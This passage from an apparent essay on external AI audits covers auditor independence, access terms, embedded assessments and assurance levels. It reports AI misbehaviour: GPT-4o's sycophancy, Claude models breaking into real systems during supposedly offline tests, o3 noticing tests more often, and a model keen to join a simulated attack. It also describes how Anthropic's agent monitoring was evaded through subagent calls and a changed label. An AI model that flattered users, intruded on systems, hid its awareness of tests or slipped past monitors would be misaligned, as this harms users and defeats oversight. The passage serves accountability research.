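Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) shows how much outsiders can learn from outputs alone. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of women with darker skin.

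The companies had far better access and could have run this test themselves. The outside auditors contributed the question of how accuracy varied across combinations of sex and skin type, and a set of photographs balanced well enough to answer it.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the original audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity prompted the repairs, though a comparison of five companies can't prove it. An internal report with the same figures might have led to the same repairs, or the companies might have ignored it.

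External auditors can also examine a product under its users' real conditions, which a company's own tests may fail to reproduce. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

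An external audit might not have prevented this. The auditors would have needed access to the new version before its release, and they would have had to test it for flattery. They could have used the sycophancy tests that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had published in 2023. Testers inside OpenAI had noticed something wrong, but the decision went against them. An auditor who could report directly to the board, whether employed by OpenAI or not, might have given their doubts more weight.

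Requiring an outside auditor does little good if the audit examines too little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope is apparently too narrow to change much about how employers behave, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

Preparing for an external review can uncover incidents even before the outside reviewers have examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

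Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review turned up no further incidents as serious as the four. METR would have struggled to run a search of that size from outside, but Anthropic might not have found the missing transcripts without METR's request.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

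Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Its argument combines claims about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do and what would stop them. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

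Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report, so they could judge the evidence Anthropic had chosen to include but could not look for evidence it had left out. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

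Why they agree affects how long their agreement can last. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the finding no longer applies when the company trains a more capable one. Good safeguards might have carried over to the next model, at least for a while.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who had only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the examples. It had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

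METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

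The next review of that subject, in November, drew on much more material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

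Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection applies equally to embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties have not stopped it from criticising, but a more distant auditor might have been harsher.

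### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to grade their independence instead of just declaring it. They have in mind audits of AI agents, which auditors increasingly carry out with agents of their own. An auditor whose agent runs on the same model as the auditee's may fail to see the same faults, however independent its staff are. They therefore give each audit three grades from 0 to 3:

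| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two sides' AI systems share | Who could alter the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the AI provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody afterwards, though the provider could fabricate a record at the start |
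| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor obtains its data independently | Only someone who broke the protected hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company that wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. A regulator's auditor that relied on the agent's own account of its work would get 0 overall.

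The middle column shows a weakness that the distinction between internal and external audits doesn't cover. Anthropic's risk report, for instance, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which covers models from Claude's own family. Claude might still point out a bad argument, but its approval is weak evidence that the assessment has no blind spots.

### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

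Suppose suppliers send the purchasing agent 1,000 forged insurance certificates, and it misses 100 of them. A second agent checks the same certificates and also misses 10 per cent. If its mistakes are independent of the purchasing agent's, it will catch about 90 of the 100 forgeries that the purchasing agent missed. If both agents miss exactly the same forgeries, it will catch none of those 100.

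For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss a fault is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two agents' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If p is 0.1, the chance that both miss a forgery is 0.01 when ρ is 0 and 0.1 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, the chance is 0.055, so the second agent would catch only 45 of the 100 forgeries that the first missed.

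Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. In terms of independent opinions, n equally correlated reviewers are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between reviewers is 0.5, even a thousand of them provide less information than two independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Buying models from several vendors therefore helps less than one would expect from the number of vendors.

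### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to what they consider a conventional internal audit of an agent. The company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to read the AI provider's ordinary logs. They conclude that this audit would find 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent had missed and that left a trace in the logs.

Nobody has measured this figure. It follows from three assumptions:

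- Each agent misses 10 per cent of faults.
- When one of them misses a fault, there is a 90 per cent chance that the cause is something they share. This makes ρ about 0.89.
- The internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults that its agent catches.

With these values, the chance that both agents miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.09, or about 0.0901, so the second agent catches 9.9 of every 100 faults that the first misses. The team reports 60 per cent of those, or about 5.9.

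Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge how much their answer depends on the inputs. When they vary the shared-cause figure between 80 and 95 per cent and the reporting rate between 40 and 80 per cent, the answer ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model doesn't count false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would get an excellent score. It also leaves out any tests that the human auditors run themselves, which for a competent team could be most of the work.

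They also conclude that this audit detects no faults in two of four classes, one of which is an operator rewriting the log afterwards. This doesn't depend on the 90 or 60 per cent figures. It follows from their assumption that an auditor can detect these faults only in records that reveal tampering, and ordinary logs don't reveal it.

In the model, a company gains more by changing its auditor's technology than by changing its auditor. An external firm that uses the auditee's model family catches and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults in its worst classes, even with records that reveal tampering. An internal team with unrelated technology and well-protected records catches and reports 51.6 per cent. The direction of this result is believable, because an auditor with a different employer can still share the auditee's blind spots. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed values, and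 under a less generous assumption about the unrelated technology the internal team's figure falls to 30.6 per cent.

The comparison also shows a flaw in the overall grade. The internal team gets 1 because it belongs to the auditee. An audit with 2 in every column gets 2, yet it catches only 45.8 per cent in its worst classes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

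The reporting rates need similar caution because the model bases them on who controls the auditor. It sets them at 60 per cent for an internal team, 90 per cent for a firm the auditee pays and 100 per cent for an auditor a third party appoints. But control of the auditor doesn't always determine whether findings can be published. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and a company could promise to publish whatever its internal auditors found.

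Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the assumptions with measurements by planting known faults in test agents. These would include hidden instructions in a supplier's note, duplicate invoices with altered payment details, rewritten logs, and records that were false from the start. Auditing agents that share varying amounts of technology with the test agents would then look for the faults. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could count how often a test agent and its auditor missed the same one, and check whether the grades predicted these shared misses.

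Such a study would need panels of at least three reviewers from the same model family, because results from two cannot distinguish between two explanations for correlated misses. Some faults may defeat every reviewer in the family, or some may be harder to find than others, so that each extra reviewer still has a chance of catching them. With two reviewers and the correlation from the panel of judges, both explanations predict that about 4.9 per cent of faults escape. With nine reviewers, 4.6 per cent would escape if some faults defeat the whole family, compared with 0.9 per cent in one example where some faults are only harder to find.

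## Who decides what outside auditors see

Even an independent auditor with good tools can usually examine only what the company agrees to show, and the contract often determines what the auditor may publish. The same auditor can get very different terms within weeks. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, none of which had a right to approve the text. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up.

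In June, OpenAI gave fairly good access, supplying the final model, a "railfree" version and the full reasoning text. A company can give generous access to a model and still control what the public learns about it.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and to the models' full reasoning text. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. This gave the companies control over much of the evidence in the public report, though METR wrote it and controlled its conclusions.

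METR described these terms openly, and each could bias the findings in its own way:

- **Silent exit.** A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. Companies with the worst results had the most reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.
- **Redaction.** Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims disappeared without notice, which could make a worrying conclusion look weaker than it was.
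- **Advance notice.** The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response, but it did not need their consent, so this term probably did little harm.
- **Future cooperation.** METR depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader therefore can't use the report to work out which of the four is the most careful.

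These pressures mostly favour the companies, so they give little reason to doubt the report's worrying conclusion that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. They give more reason to be cautious about its reassuring conclusion that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that companies can report only what they know. In a separate exercise that the report also drew on, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring of internal agents. The monitors missed "subagent" calls, in which one agent passes work to another. They also covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR called this second flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed the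 subagent bug within 24 hours of hearing about it, which suggests that the responsible staff had not known about it and could not have reported it in a questionnaire.

### What employee-like access adds

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes the METR exercise at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In an embedded assessment, outside auditors get access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, usually while working in its offices. They can test live systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare what they learn from each.

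Access to a company's systems helps an auditor when the company's summary is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal agent traffic, but its monitors of reasoning text did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who had only the percentage would have had little reason to ask about those tests. With access to the monitoring system, the auditor could have run a cybersecurity test and checked whether the monitor received it.

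Embedded auditors could also study a model during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. If a model later learns to reason about being tested without writing that reasoning down, an auditor who receives only the finished model may find no sign of it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument. Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders would usually test a model. This is a strong argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show that embedded auditors would have caught the problem, since OpenAI's own staff noticed a message board weeks before the attack and didn't recognize its importance.

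### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a company and its auditors should settle in advance, and make a recommendation on each:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do auditors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment |
| How do they gather evidence? | Through systems, staff and documents, with a stated reason for any refusal |
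| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted work after serious incidents or major changes |
| What does the contract cover? | Access rights, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, under their own editorial control |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

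A continuous presence would let auditors update their findings about monitoring, which go out of date quickly. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the auditors may run out of time before they understand the systems. If companies choose the dates, they may invite auditors only when they expect good results. Surprise visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would make it harder for companies to prepare a flattering picture, but an AI company might need time to arrange secure devices and supervision.

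Other industries already have permanent inspectors. American regulators station at least two at each nuclear plant and keep a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The AI proposals are somewhat weaker, because an AI company could ask its auditors to leave and a bank can't do that with its examiners.

There is still little evidence from AI companies. Charnock and colleagues had two completed engagements to draw on, the three-week exercise at Anthropic and the six-day investigation at OpenAI. They knew of no one who had tried an embedded audit of agents' permissions and security controls, one of the three areas they want every embedded audit to cover. They also thank the chief executive and head of research of Apollo, one of the few organisations that could do this work, for comments on the paper. A continuous presence seems justified for monitoring systems that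 change every week, but nobody has yet shown that auditors find more faults this way than through repeated visits at the same cost.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to host an outside review team with "ongoing access". According to Charnock and colleagues, the pledge includes desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

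The weak point is the term "commercially sensitive", because almost any detailed account of how a company trains and uses its models could help a competitor. Anthropic withheld much of METR's most informative evidence on AI-driven research for that reason. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to state whether redactions affect their conclusions. That would warn readers about missing evidence, but they still couldn't judge it for themselves. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could narrow or end it.

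### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but a long one would leave customers unaware of a fault they might want to avoid.

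OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each agreed to do:

- **Apollo Research** would send six people for four months to investigate whether models subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model, records of its training and the results of monitoring. Within the agreed limits, it would set its own priorities. The two organisations also had a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
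- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, would examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies models' internals, would help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience would be OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company.

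Transluce's task matters because a company's own alignment tests can give false reassurance. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' full reasoning text, selected tests, many earlier transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each embedded employee. It covers the computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce can request more access, and it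 will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If the purchasing agent's maker imposed this term, an auditor could discover that the riskier internal model was sabotaging code and then publish a report covering only the model on sale. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would learn of such a problem, but the public would not. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

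Apollo's terms allow it to publish something an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the purchasing agent's auditor that the safety filter is off. The auditor could confirm this by placing a fraudulent test order. But if the engineer says that a manager ignored a warning about the filter, there may be no test to run, and the company could refuse to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

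Employees may also find it hard to approach an assessor discreetly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

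OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him in October. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's own description of its access supports the complaint that the pilot falls short of the promise.

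### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an investigation of whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Less than three weeks later, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much Apollo would see.

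In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety, which doesn't address the audit's scope.

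Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment, so it might have planned to start with limited access and expand it later. But it had promised "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with access to only one part of one model's training. The public statements don't show what the two sides had agreed in writing.

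If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could answer very few of the questions it set out to investigate. It might make the important finding that this part of the training rewarded subversion. If it found nothing, the result would not apply to the rest of that model's training or to other models. Training records also can't show what models did later, when employees used them. Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that even before the dispute, Apollo had said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

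Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the silent-exit term of METR's earlier project, a similar dispute might have left one company out of a report without explanation. But Chen's response suggests that an auditor who uses this right while still negotiating for access may suffer for it.

### Objections to deep access, and the remedies

Auditors in a company's offices may learn trade secrets by overhearing plans or seeing work unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating auditors from unrelated teams, limiting their permissions, logging their activity and checking what they take away. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work under similar limits, in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, experts read source code on a secured computer from which they can't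 remove copies. A waiting period before auditors could join a competitor would also help. With strict enough rules, an auditor might be less likely than an employee to take secrets to a competitor, since employees can often move there directly.

A company could abuse the same controls. If it can read an auditor's notes, it will know which questions are coming and who has talked to the auditor. Having a third party hold the notes in escrow could protect both sides better.

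Remote auditors need passwords or access keys, and a thief who steals them might copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. Working on site with company devices reduces this danger, because the auditor's own network never connects to the model. An auditor's program could also analyse the weights inside a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, and release only the result, so neither side would have to show the other its secrets. But the auditor would have to know what to measure, and an enclave can't reveal that a team ignored an alert.

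A company doesn't always have to release sensitive material in bulk, or at all. Apollo has suggested starting with tests that the auditor writes and the company runs on versions of a model saved during training, then moving to direct inspection. This lets the company build trust before it allows direct inspection, but in the first stage the auditor has to rely on the company to run the tests honestly. Apollo also proposes examining a sample of training exercises. If flawed exercises were common, a fairly small random sample would probably include one, but the auditor would have to control the selection and recognise the flaw.

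Cryptographic proofs could help keep a company honest about which model it tested. The company would publish a code that commits it to one set of weights. It could then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a stated test score. This would prevent the company from substituting a better-behaved model, but it wouldn't show that the test was good or that customers use the same weights. Proofs for very large models also require a lot of computing. OpenAI's pilot relies on simpler protections, such as company devices, vetted staff and contracts.

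Agent logs and internal messages can contain personal information about customers and employees. Medical researchers face the same problem, and often work in controlled environments where someone screens their results before release. An AI auditor could have a program search all the transcripts and then read only a small sample. This protects privacy but makes the audit somewhat less accurate, because the program may overlook the transcripts that matter most.

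A company that invites auditors in takes a legal risk, because their findings may be used as evidence against it. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that never commissions such a report avoids this risk, so voluntary audits can put more open companies at a disadvantage. Contracts can require auditors to tell the company about any legal demand for their findings, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. Auditors also need protection, such as a promise that the company won't sue them for good-faith tests within the agreed scope. Requiring every company to be audited would address the disadvantage more directly.

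**Accidents during testing.** OpenAI describes an outside cybersecurity test in which models were supposed to attack a simulated environment without internet access. A configuration mistake connected them to the internet, and one model broke into a real website that had the same address as the fictional target. Running such tests in-house would not be enough to prevent this, because Anthropic and Meta have had similar accidents in their own testing. Whoever runs the test has to check that the environment is isolated before the model starts.

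**Capture.** Auditors who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating auditors, and having auditors who don't work on site review the findings. Rotation is difficult because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems and few people are qualified. Even with these measures, the company still decides whether to invite the auditor back, which is the main source of pressure.

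### What the law gives auditors

A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but current rules mostly require companies to use outside auditors without specifying what the auditors may see.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a working standard. Companies that sign it must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, but the Code does not define what counts as "appropriate" access for them. The regulator, the EU's AI Office, has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to programming interfaces and source code. The draft implementing rules described earlier would let it request any access the provider's own employees have. An expert working for the AI Office could then have far better access than an evaluator the company hires.

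California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these summaries about models the public never sees. But the company writes the summaries, and the reporting requirement doesn't give outside auditors a right to inspect the models or the records behind them.

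Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire one each year to audit their compliance with the law. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote do not set a level of access. An auditor would presumably need enough records to judge compliance, but might still not get the weights, the agents' traces or permission to test the live system.

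The voluntary White House accord dates from September 2026, and in December its six signatories agreed on deadlines for its commitments. According to Stan, by 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may examine or whether anyone will publish the results.

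OpenAI presents its embedded pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the pilot does meet them, a company could honour the accord with an auditor whose access it can limit and whose findings about internal models the public may never see.

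## What an audit report can claim

Once a company has decided what an auditor may see, the auditor has to decide what the evidence supports. The auditor can report that the audit found no failure, but this supports the claim that the system has none only if the audit would probably have caught one.

Let q be the chance, before the audit, that a product has a particular fault, and d the chance that the audit would find the fault if it were there. If the audit raises no false alarms, the chance that the product has the fault despite a clean result is:

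q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose the chance of a fault before the audit, q, is 20 per cent. If the chance that the audit would detect a fault that is present, d, is 0.9, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 2 per cent. If d is 0.3, the chance is still about 15 per cent, and if d is 0, it stays at 20 per cent.

Access and the unit of analysis largely determine d, the chance of detecting a problem, and a poor choice of either can make it zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who tested only the public product could have seen the filters working, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that they were off for contractors.

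It is also hard to know d for a search of the right material. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed one of the four known incidents. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It reports that the new scan also caught all four known incidents. This is some evidence that the scan worked, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one-in-16 chance of catching all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse on incidents of another kind.

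### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade confidence in an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | When they thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with reasoning text and token scores; filters that the auditor can switch off; managers' written statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
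| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

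At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't find abilities that only skilled testers could bring out, systems the company hasn't disclosed, or deliberate concealment. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.

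**At AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the audited version is the one in use. A typical conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one product. The auditor can catch sloppy work, selective reporting of good results and staff who ignore written policy. It can still miss hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas it didn't sample.

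At **AAL-3**, all the company's activities are in scope unless otherwise agreed. The auditor could conclude that computing records rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The audit should detect most concealment, as well as changes that invalidate earlier findings. The remaining risks include sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties and tampering in the hardware supply chain.

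**AAL-4.** Like an arms inspector, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. For example, the auditor might conclude that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The auditor should be able to detect fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system that lack its safeguards. Completely new methods of evasion and attacks on unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography could still succeed.

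The levels grade confidence, not safety. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Whether the dates held

AAL-1 was a safe prediction because AI companies were already using outside evaluations that Fortune (2026) compared to this level when the proposal appeared in January.

Audits so far have met only some of the requirements for AAL-2. METR examined internal models at four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but the assessment window was four weeks and much of the evidence came from the companies' own answers. METR's autumn assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic used extensive non-public data but addressed one narrow question. Apollo's planned four months at OpenAI would be long enough, but Apollo and OpenAI are still arguing about the scope. None of these clearly combines the time, internal access, interviews and checks on live systems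 that AAL-2 requires, so the mid-2026 date looks too early.

Early 2027 also looks optimistic for AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues made that date conditional on large investments starting soon. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access resembles one part of AAL-3, but Anthropic can redact the results and end the arrangement. At AAL-3, auditors would have authority to examine any system, and someone other than the audited company would pay them.

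### One scale for several qualities

The levels combine how deeply auditors look, how much of the company they cover, how long they stay, and how much they trust what the company tells them. Real audits can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

METR's Frontier Risk Report had the breadth of a high AAL but the duration of a low one. METR's assessment at Anthropic had unusually deep access, but its answer about the speed of research couldn't support a conclusion about, for example, the security of the company's model weights. The Hugging Face investigators read the full reasoning of an unreleased model, which is much more access than AAL-1 involves, but they had only six days and seven agreed questions.

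An audit with deep access may still not be trustworthy. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an auditor with white-box access may be looking at records that the company could have altered. They would therefore describe an audit by separately stating what it examined, how much access it had and their three grades of independence.

Even the grade for evidence leaves something out, because a record can be genuine but incomplete. One project monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had changed it, but the record would still cover only the beginning of the page.

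Brundage and colleagues have sensible reasons for a single scale. Readers need to know how far they can rely on an audit, and accountants already tell them by offering "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Greater assurance costs more, so a buyer can choose a level that suits the stakes. A government could require a stated level before buying AI for hospitals or defence. If the aim is to judge a whole company, the qualities have to rise together, because a weakness in any of them could allow a serious mistake.

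That last reason is convincing for conclusions about a company, but not for narrower ones. METR's conclusions about research speed at Anthropic may deserve high confidence, and its conclusions about Anthropic's overall risk much less. It would be better to give each conclusion its own level than to give one level to the whole audit. This would be a modest change, because Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and already want every report to give its scope and reasoning as well as its level.

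### Stating the access behind a result

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard checklist for the background to an evaluation. It covers six things:

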